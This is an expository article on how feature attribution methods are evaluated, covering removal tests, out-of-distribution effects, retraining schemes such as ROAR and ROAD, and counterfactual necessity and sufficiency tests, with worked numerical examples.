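# Testing feature attributions with counterfactuals and minimal edits

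## Feature attributions, removal tests and counterfactuals

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of a model's input mattered to a single prediction. The parts, called features, are words in a text, pixels in an image or columns in a table. People use attributions to debug models and to decide how far to trust an output. Dozens of methods exist, and they often give conflicting scores for the same prediction, so researchers need ways to test them.

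The usual test removes the features with the highest attribution scores and measures how much the prediction changes. Other tests alter those features instead, by rewriting a word or adjusting a number, and check whether the model gives a different answer. An altered input that gets a different prediction is called a counterfactual.

Take a classifier that reads film reviews and outputs the probability that a review is positive. Suppose it outputs 0.90 for "The plot drags, but the acting is superb." An attribution might give "superb" a score of 0.55, "drags" a score of −0.06, and every other word something close to zero. A positive score means that the word pushed the output towards "positive", and a negative score means that it pushed the other way. (The numbers here are invented, and the same sentence will serve again below.)

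### How the methods compute their scores

Let f(x) be the model's output for the predicted class, and let x₁ to x_d be the d features of the input x. The most direct method, leave-one-out erasure, deletes one feature, runs the model again, and records the drop in f as that feature's score. If the full review gets 0.90 and the review without "superb" gets 0.35, the score of "superb" is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55.

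The gradient method leaves every feature in place and takes the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount. For text, the derivative is with respect to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Both gradient methods look only at the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and that can mislead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), evaluated at x = 1. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, so the feature accounts for nearly everything. But the curve has flattened out by the time it reaches 1, and the gradient there is only 0.034. Integrated gradients repairs this by adding up the gradient along a straight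 line from a baseline input x′ (all zeros, say) to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example this gives the full 0.993. With any number of features, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).

LIME makes many copies of the input with random features masked, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. If features are added to an empty input one at a time, the Shapley value of feature i is the change in output when it is added, averaged over every possible order. An exact calculation requires the model's output for all 2^d subsets of the d features, so in practice software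 samples subsets. Absent features also have to be replaced with something, commonly values from a reference input.

The choice of stand-in, or baseline, can change the attribution substantially. Sarpong and Commey work through f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½ of the credit. From a baseline of (1, 0), it gives x₂ all the credit, because only x₂ has changed. Both results are correct, since each measures the change from its own baseline. In practice, some of the disagreement between methods probably also arises because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a value of 1 would mean identical orderings).

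### Faithfulness, and the missing answer key

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation, such as a feature attribution, reflects what the model actually does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and one that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.

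Usefulness to people doesn't show that an attribution is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would signal a wrong answer, even though the highlights would carry no information about which words the model used.

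Human judgement can't establish whether an attribution is correct, because annotators don't know which words drove the prediction. They can mark the words that *ought* to matter, but the model may rely on something else. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a faithful attribution will highlight the road, and an evaluator who compares it with a hand-drawn box around the car will wrongly mark it down.

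Researchers can partly get around this by planting a shortcut in the training data, such as an odd word that always comes with one label. They confirm that the trained model uses the shortcut, then check whether the attribution ranks that word near the top. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol of this sort by Bastings and colleagues. The test has a known correct answer, but only for models with a planted shortcut, and a method that finds a planted word may do worse on the subtler cues a model learns by itself.

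For a long time, many researchers did not test their explanations at all. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. A heat map that looks reasonable is at best evidence that the attribution is plausible. If a heat map looks odd, either the attribution or the model may be at fault.

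The remaining way to test an attribution is by experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more. If those claims are right, changing the important parts should change the prediction, and changing the unimportant parts should not. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to define faithfulness. For a given family of interventions and a given tolerance, an attribution is faithful if its scores predict the interventions' effects within that tolerance and the model's training covered the kind of altered input they produce.

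The same attribution can pass a faithfulness test under one kind of intervention and fail under another, which is why Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong on some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure how faithful a method is on a given model and task rather than declare it faithful or not.

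### Removal tests

For images, the standard tests are the deletion and insertion curves that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. Rank the pixels by score. For deletion, blank out the top-ranked pixels a few at a time and plot the model's output for the predicted class as they go. For insertion, start from an empty canvas and restore the pixels in the same order. The area under each curve is the result. If x₋ₛ is the image without its top s pixels and x₊ₛ is the canvas with only those s pixels restored, then

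$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(x_{-s}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(x_{+s})$$

A good attribution has a low deletion score, because the model's output drops early as pixels are deleted, and a high insertion score, because the output recovers early as they are inserted. Studies normally delete or insert every pixel, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some stop at 50%, 30% or 3.6%.

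The formulas don't define "blank", and Petsiuk and colleagues used a different definition for each curve. For insertion, they used a heavily blurred copy of the image as the canvas, because on a plain canvas an oval patch of restored pixels can look like a balloon, and the classifier may respond to that. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but they affect the scores. The blurred canvas raised the insertion scores of every method they compared.

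For text, the usual pair of metrics comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer. Let r be the set of words that the attribution selects, and x∖r the text without them:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the selected words lowered the output. For sufficiency, lower is better, because a small difference means that the selected words alone reproduce the prediction. In the film review, removing "superb" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.55. If the model outputs 0.97 for "superb" alone, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07, which is a good score even though it is negative. Most attributions rank the words and don't give a fixed set r, so DeYoung and colleagues compute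 both metrics for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the results.

In their results on film reviews, LIME and attention weights rank differently on plausibility and faithfulness. Attention weights are the weights that a network places on words as it combines them. They agreed better with the human annotations, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME on a scale from 0 to 1. A random ranking scored 0.259, so LIME barely beat chance. On comprehensiveness, LIME scored higher, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

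Their results also show the risk of reading one such score on its own, since attention can beat a random ranking on one metric and do worse on another. On e-SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs averaging 16 words or word pieces, attention did slightly better than the random ranking on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081, where higher is better) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

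Leave-one-out erasure raises a separate problem because it computes its scores with the same operation that comprehensiveness applies. As a result, no other method can score higher on comprehensiveness when r is a single word, and a high score is then weak evidence that the attribution would hold up under other kinds of change. The main objection to removal tests is that all these metrics feed the model blanked images or broken sentences that may be unlike anything in its training data.

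DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency metric keeps the selected words and deletes the rest, so the model receives a fragment. A sufficiency *test*, as the term is used from here on, holds the selected features fixed, gives the other features new values, and checks whether the prediction stays the same, so the model always receives a complete input. For the review, that means keeping "superb" and varying the other words, as in "The script is clumsy, but the music is superb." A necessity test changes only the selected features and checks whether the prediction flips. An attribution can do well on the sufficiency metric and badly on the sufficiency test, for example if the model classifies "superb" alone as positive but classifies an otherwise negative review containing it as negative.

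### Counterfactuals

Counterfactuals were first used in this field as explanations in their own right. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them as explanations that people subject to automated decisions could use without understanding the model. Each explanation gives the values that led to the actual result and other values that would have changed it, with everything else the same. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £36,000.

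To find such an input, they reuse the machinery of training. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs match the labels. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input x′ until the output matches a new target y′:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is a prediction loss, which is large when the model's output is far from the target y′. The second is the distance from the original input. The number λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the search solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck in a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other solutions are also useful because they describe different ways to reach the same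 outcome.

For the distance they suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data. The division puts features on a common scale. If incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median and the number of credit cards typically lies one from its median, then a £10,000 rise and one extra card cost the same. Summing absolute differences, rather than squares, also favours solutions that change a few features and leave the others exactly as they were, and those are easier to read.

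A good counterfactual is valid, minimal and realistic. Validity is whether the model gives the changed input the different prediction, and the flip rate is the share of inputs for which it does. Minimality is how little has changed, measured as a count of altered features or as a distance. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) treats these as separate goals, calling the count sparsity and the distance similarity. Realism is how likely the changed input is under the data distribution or, more loosely, whether anyone might meet such an input in practice.

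The labels vary between papers. Sokol and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean realism, not how convincing an explanation looks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports the flip rate as "faithfulness", although a high flip rate shows only that the edits worked.

The objective above has terms for validity and minimality but none for realism, and the three properties can conflict. Wachter and colleagues point out that their search is essentially the one that produces adversarial perturbations, small changes found by an optimizer that flip a classifier's answer. For images these changes can be almost invisible, apparently because the altered picture lies slightly outside the space of real images. Such a counterfactual is valid and very close to the original, but a person learns almost nothing from it.

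### Two ways to test an attribution with counterfactuals

A researcher can test an attribution by letting a search procedure or a language model change only the k features with the highest scores, then recording whether the prediction flips. In the review, if an attribution ranks "superb" first, the edit can produce "The plot drags, but the acting is wooden", which should change the prediction to negative. If it ranks "plot" first, the edit can only produce sentences like "The pacing drags, but the acting is superb", which will hardly move the output. Over many inputs, the better attribution flips more predictions at the same k, or needs smaller changes to flip them.

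This design is a necessity test that an attribution can clearly fail. The absolute flip rate depends partly on the editor's skill, so it is more informative to compare flip rates between attributions, or with randomly chosen features, using the same editor. A flip shows that changing the selected features can alter the prediction, but changing other features might also alter it.

The alternative is to generate the counterfactual without reference to the attribution and compare the two afterwards. If C is the set of features that the counterfactual changed, a simple score is the share of C that also lies in T. For text, the researcher first has to align the two versions to see which words changed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* does this by finding the shortest series of replacements, deletions and insertions that turns the original into the counterfactual.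 It tests the counterfactual instead of the attribution, using evidence about which parts of the input matter to the decision to check whether the model's edits changed those parts.

That reversal points to a weakness of the free comparison. When an attribution and a counterfactual disagree, the disagreement does not show which of them is wrong, and sometimes neither is. The function x₁x₂ at (1, 1) is again an example. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a minimal counterfactual changes only one feature, and which one it changes may depend on where the search started. An attribution of ½ to each feature is reasonable here, but the overlap score would treat half of that credit as misplaced if it penalised important features that the counterfactual left unchanged.

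Wachter and colleagues point out, in discussing discrimination, that if a counterfactual changes a person's race along with the decision, then, for the distance functions they use, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. If the counterfactual leaves race unchanged, the decision may still depend on race, because the search may have found a smaller change to other features. Similarly, a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence against a high attribution for that feature. Evidence against an attribution of zero is much stronger when changing the feature alone flips the prediction, though the baseline can still matter. For example, integrated gradients with the baseline (1, 0) gives x₁ an attribution of exactly zero, even though changing x₁ alone takes the output from 1 to 0.

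## Why removing features produces inputs the model has not learned to handle

### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

Engineers normally test a model on data that resemble its training data. A photograph with half its pixels painted grey, or a review with the adjectives cut out, is unlike anything in the training data, which makes it an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Training did not determine what the model should output for such an input, so Sarpong and Commey call the output extrapolation.

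When a model's output drops after a feature is removed, the cause may be the missing information or the model's unfamiliarity with the altered input. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph of the ImageNet collection with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the same network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, so the drop was probably due more to the unfamiliar images than to missing information.

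They also built an artificial dataset in which they knew the right ranking. Each example had 16 features, generated by

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Here z, η and ε are random draws, and the vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features depend on z, which determines the label. Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the other twelve on top, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the top-ranked features were important. When they retrained the model at each step, accuracy held until all twelve were gone.

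In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply that, for a single trained model, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the prediction. The altered input would have been familiar only if the model had been trained on different data, and it would then have been a different model.

The artificial dataset supports them. All 16 features share the noise term η, and a least-squares model fitted to the full data uses the twelve "uninformative" features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing those twelve features hurt the model because it was using them. The retrained models could do without them, but an attribution explains the original model.

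Hase and colleagues still think that OOD inputs are a bad basis for a test, but for a different reason. Readers expect an attribution to reflect how the model learned to treat features as evidence. On an OOD input, the training data give little guidance, so the output depends heavily on the random seed for the network's starting weights and on the model's prior, the tendencies that come from its design and settings. Hase and colleagues call attributions based on such outputs "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

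One example is BERT, a language model, trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score a word, a researcher replaces it with the mask token, a special symbol that stands for a blank. Each input is only one word, so the altered input is always the same. Every score is therefore the difference between the model's output for the word and f(mask), its output for the mask token. The dictionary doesn't include the mask token, so the sentiment training doesn't determine f(mask).

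Suppose two such models agree on every real word, and both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "wooden" a 0.95 probability of being negative. One model outputs 0.5 for the mask token, so both words get a score of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The other gives the mask token a 0.8 probability of being positive, so "superb" gets 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and "wooden" gets 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. In that model, negative words look five times as important as positive ones purely because of the seed.

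This case is extreme because masking removes the entire input. When only one word of a long review is masked, the remaining text constrains the output, so the seed presumably matters less. The seed should matter more for the sufficiency metric, which can leave as little as 5% of the text in place.

### What the replacement value adds

Any stand-in for a missing feature has a meaning of its own. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature. Zero is a common stand-in, but a blood sugar of zero would be fatal. And if a patient did have a reading of zero, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give blood sugar no importance, because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference from the baseline. For the same reason, a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, so the attribution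 for the article's photograph of a killer whale does not highlight the black parts of the whale.

A deletion test that paints pixels black tends to favour attributions that rank bright pixels highly, whatever the model uses, because painting a black pixel black changes nothing. Replacing pixels with a blurred copy of the image favours attributions that highlight fine detail, because smooth areas barely change when blurred. Random noise will match some pixels by chance.

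*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two effects of replacing a feature's value: deletion, the loss of the information in the original value, and spoofing, the insertion of false information by the new one. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different but ordinary input or, if the new value contradicts the rest, as something that never occurred in training. Setting a patient's blood sugar to zero could have either effect. The model may respond as it would to a patient with dangerously low blood sugar, or it may treat the input as unfamiliar because no patient in the data has a zero beside otherwise normal readings. Hase and colleagues are therefore right that the replacement caused the drop, but only the part of the drop due to deletion measures how much the model needed the feature.

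To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson use the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

M(x) is the model's normal output, Mₐ(x) is its output with the constant a in place of the original value, and L measures how far apart the two are. No constant carries information about x, so they all remove the same information, and any damage beyond what a* causes must come from spoofing.

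They tested this on the internal components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, using a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, replacing its value with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as using zero, 17.7% as much as using a value from another input, and 33.0% as much as using the average value. So for a typical component, most of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. The share may well differ for pixels or words. Finding the best constant, a*, also takes a separate optimisation for each component.

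The choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best on a deletion test. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove this for a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Setting feature i to zero subtracts wᵢxᵢ from the output, so the best ranking orders the features by wᵢxᵢ. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both give this ranking. If the test instead adds random noise ξ to the feature, the output changes by wᵢξ, which doesn't depend on xᵢ, so the plain gradient, wᵢ, becomes optimal. Suppose two features have weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 1. Zeroing removes 10 from the output through x₁ and 3 through x₂, but the same amount of noise has three times as much effect through x₂.

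Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and found that deletion rankings depended heavily on what replaced the removed features. Insertion rankings were steadier, but this reflects a flaw in the test. Insertion starts from a blank image, and 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still far out of distribution, so the methods that score best are those that bring the image into distribution in the fewest steps.

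One study measured how much information each replacement for removed features took away and how far it pushed images out of distribution. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures, and filling the gaps with an image-generating model did not solve the problem. The study introduced a replacement image optimised to produce no activity in the network's last hidden layer. This improves the trade-off, but researchers have to compute a new image for every model.

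In tabular data, software usually stores a category such as occupation as a set of columns, with a one in a single column and zeros in the rest. Changing those columns one at a time can produce a person with two occupations or none. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by swapping the whole category for another valid one. It also uses the accuracy of a model trained on shuffled labels as a lower bound. Removing all the information from the inputs should not push a model's accuracy below this bound, so lower accuracy suggests that the test inputs were out of distribution.

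### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem by training new models on the altered data, a procedure they called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The researcher ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution score and replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. The researcher then trains new models from scratch on the altered training images and measures their accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on three image collections, training five models on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 models in all.

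Removing the pixels chosen by popular methods such as the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) hurt accuracy less than removing random pixels. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the model, did at least as well as these methods. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared scores over 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the scores across the copies, did far better than random choice.

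Besides the computation it requires, ROAR has the weakness that the artificial dataset exposed. It measures what a new model can still learn, and the new model may not need the features the old one relied on. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of a piece of information is gone.

Retraining also lets the new model learn from which pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution selects the pixels on the object's side. Once those are grey, the retrained model can infer the side from the position of the grey patch, so accuracy stays high and the attribution gets a poor score. Rong and colleagues also trained a classifier on the masks alone,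 with no image content, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

The shape of the gaps can also raise a score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it cannot add information about it, yet the blurred maps got better ROAR results in 150 of 162 comparisons. On photographs of birds, a model retrained with half the pixels missing at random reached 71% accuracy, while one retrained with a single random rectangle of the same area missing reached 28%. A network can work around scattered gaps because neighbouring pixels are similar, but a rectangle may cover the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so some of those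 methods' advantage may come from the shape of their masks.

### Better fillings and a separate evaluator

Rong and colleagues tried to hide the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, one-sixth for each direct neighbour and one-twelfth for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their smoothness. The resulting test, called RemOve And Debias (ROAD), involves no retraining.

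They tested whether eight attribution methods ranked the same when the most important pixels were removed first as when the least important were. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rank correlation was −0.01, meaning there was almost no correlation between the two rankings. With the new filling, it was 0.61. When the most important pixels were removed first, the new filling also raised the correlation between results with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84. They argue from this that retraining can be skipped, which reduced the time for one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

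Tests that agree can still be wrong, because they may share a bias. Song and colleagues also ran their blurring experiment on ROAD, and the blurred maps did better in 154 of 162 comparisons.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate model to evaluate the selected features. The paper's concern is with methods such as L2X, which trains one network to select the important features and a second to predict the label from them. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while selecting a single pixel per image. One pixel is not enough to identify a digit, but the selecting network had classified the image itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. A model retrained on those selections, as in ROAR, could learn the same code.

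Jethani and colleagues trained their evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each feature was missing with probability one half, regardless of what the image showed. EVAL-X therefore cannot learn to infer the label from which features are missing. Its accuracy was 11.4% on L2X's selections, about the same as guessing among ten digits, and 86.7% on selections from a method they designed to avoid the problem.

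EVAL-X learns from partial inputs, so these inputs are not out-of-distribution for it. But the attribution is meant to explain a different model. Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X's scores may not reflect faithfulness to that original model, which may use other features to reach the same answers.

### Leaving features out of the computation

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, can do without stand-ins for removed features. They process a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) or an image as a sequence of patches, and they can skip some of these tokens or patches. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that blacking out pixels can bias efforts to debug an image classifier and that transformers allow a more natural kind of removal.

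For text, Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove a token. They blocked the network's attention to it, replaced it with the mask token, cut it out of the sequence, set its embedding to zero, or averaged the prediction over replacement words from a language model. With each method, they removed the same randomly chosen 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens and used the remaining accuracy to estimate how familiar the altered text was to the model. They tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each, on two datasets. SNLI is for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 is for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

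Blocking attention and using the mask token worked best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best option by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the margins were 2.42 and 4.72. Zero embeddings scored up to 10.45 points below the mask token for BERT on SST-2.

Averaging over proposed words was regularly more than 10 points behind the best option, even though it was the only one that gave the model text without gaps. A likely reason is spoofing, where a word fits the gap but reverses the meaning of the sentence. This can lower accuracy even when the text looks normal, so accuracy is an imperfect measure of how far an input is out of distribution.

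A recent study of medical images shows how much the choice can matter. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant) and ran deletion tests with four kinds of removal. The black and white values lay outside the range of the real scans, and the minimum was the lowest intensity in the scan itself. Lower scores are better:

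| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Minimum | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the attribution methods are barely distinguishable from a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. Presumably the black patches disrupt the prediction wherever they are, so their order hardly matters. With blocked attention, every method in the table beats the random order by at least 0.095.

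Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of methods changes with the kind of removal. The evidence for this is weaker, at least at the top of the ranking, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places but their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The study covers a single task, and the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans.

### Training the model to handle gaps

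Blocking attention to a token puts no false value into the input, but a model trained without such gaps may still not have learned to handle them. For every example in a training batch, Hase and colleagues therefore add a copy with the same label in which a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens remain. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on inputs with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between ways of removing a token almost disappeared.

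This training would also fix the single-word classifier. The mask token would appear with both labels, so for that token the model would learn to output roughly the share of positive words in the dictionary, whatever its random seed.

It also changed the scores that attributions receive. These are the comprehensiveness scores (multiplied by 100, higher is better) for LIME and integrated gradients on five of the datasets:

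| Dataset | LIME, standard training | LIME, training with gaps | Integrated gradients, standard training | Integrated gradients, training with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.18 | 75.34 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| BoolQ | 52.02 | 36.25 | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.60 | 33.97 | 26.51 | 20.87 |
| FEVER | 33.86 | 22.06 | 17.81 | 13.69 |
| MultiRC | 39.75 | 28.57 | 15.53 | 11.84 |

Hase and colleagues think that scores on standard models are often better because out-of-distribution inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. LIME stays ahead of integrated gradients on all five datasets, so here the unfamiliar inputs distorted the size of the scores more than the ranking of the methods. Part of the difference in scores may be real, though, since a model trained on inputs with missing words may rely on different words.

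Unlike ROAR, this approach needs only one extra round of training, and it can test the explanation of a single prediction. It doesn't help someone who wants to explain a model already in use that they can't retrain.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness in a way that requires training the model on inputs with features removed. Its 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring hidden tokens. The hidden share varies from none of the text to all of it during training, so the model is used to seeing blanks. Madsen and colleagues had earlier trained on such inputs when adapting an existing model to a task, and Steerling-8B extends this to the original training.

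Steerling-8B's benchmark results are within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison can't isolate how masking affects performance, because the model has other interpretability constraints too. Training with random masks may also leave the model unprepared for some removal tests, which hide the words that matter most. For example, random masking rarely removes every word of praise from a long review.

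Most language models learn by predicting the next word in complete text, so a blank would not be a fair test of them. Their training instead prepares them for edits that turn one realistic text into another, such as replacing "superb" with "wooden". Sarpong and Commey point out that if a generative model makes the edits, that model needs to be validated too.

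## Necessity and sufficiency tests on tabular data

Tables suit counterfactual tests well because an edit can be as simple as replacing one number with another, and the result is still a complete row. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) uses such edits to test the necessity and sufficiency of the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest.

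### But-for causes

A feature's value is a but-for cause of a prediction if changing only that value would change the prediction. Take a model with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. At the input (1, 1, 1) the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers it to 0.2 and flips the prediction, so x₁ = 1 is a but-for cause. Setting only x₂ or only x₃ to 0 leaves 0.5, which still meets the threshold, so neither value is a but-for cause by itself. Setting both to 0 leaves 0.4 and flips the prediction, so the two values are a but-for cause as a pair.

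Mothilal and colleagues take the definition from Joseph Halpern's work on causation, which also has a broader category, the actual cause. A feature is an actual cause if it would determine the prediction under some setting of the other features. Here x₂ is an actual cause because it would determine the prediction if x₃ were 0. This makes all three features actual causes, so the category doesn't help rank them.

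A value is sufficient if it guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. None of the three passes, since even x₁ contributes only 0.4 by itself. Strict necessity and sufficiency are rare in real models too, so Mothilal and colleagues replace them with probabilities:

$$\alpha = \Pr\big(y \neq y^* \text{ after } x_j \leftarrow a' \,\big|\, x_j = a,\; x_{-j} = b\big), \qquad \beta = \Pr\big(y = y^* \,\big|\, x_j \leftarrow a\big)$$

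Here y* is the original prediction, a is the original value of feature xⱼ, and b stands for the original values of all the other features. The necessity probability α is the share of new values a′ for xⱼ that change the prediction while the other features stay at b. The sufficiency probability β is the share of settings of the other features that preserve the prediction while xⱼ stays at a.

Trying every value would take too long, so they estimate both with a counterfactual generator. For each of N test inputs they request n different counterfactuals, and they count the valid ones that come back:

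$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(CF_i \text{ changing only } x_j)}{nN}$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(CF_i \text{ changing any features})}{nN} - \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(CF_i \text{ with } x_j \text{ fixed})}{nN}$$

The subtraction allows for the generator's own failures, since it may not deliver all n counterfactuals even when it is free to change everything.

### A model with two features

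One of their examples shows how these scores can differ from an attribution. A model outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. Both features range from 0 to 1, and the input is (1, 1), which gives a sum of 0.55. Lowering x₁ to 0.88 flips the prediction by bringing the sum to 0.496, and lowering x₂ to 0.49 flips it by bringing the sum to 0.499. Both features are therefore but-for causes, and if the researcher requests one counterfactual for each, both get a necessity of 1. LIME gives x₁ a score of 0.34 and x₂ a score of 0.07. SHAP gives them 0.69 and 0.28 when it replaces absent features with values from the training data, and 1 and 0 when it replaces them with the median.

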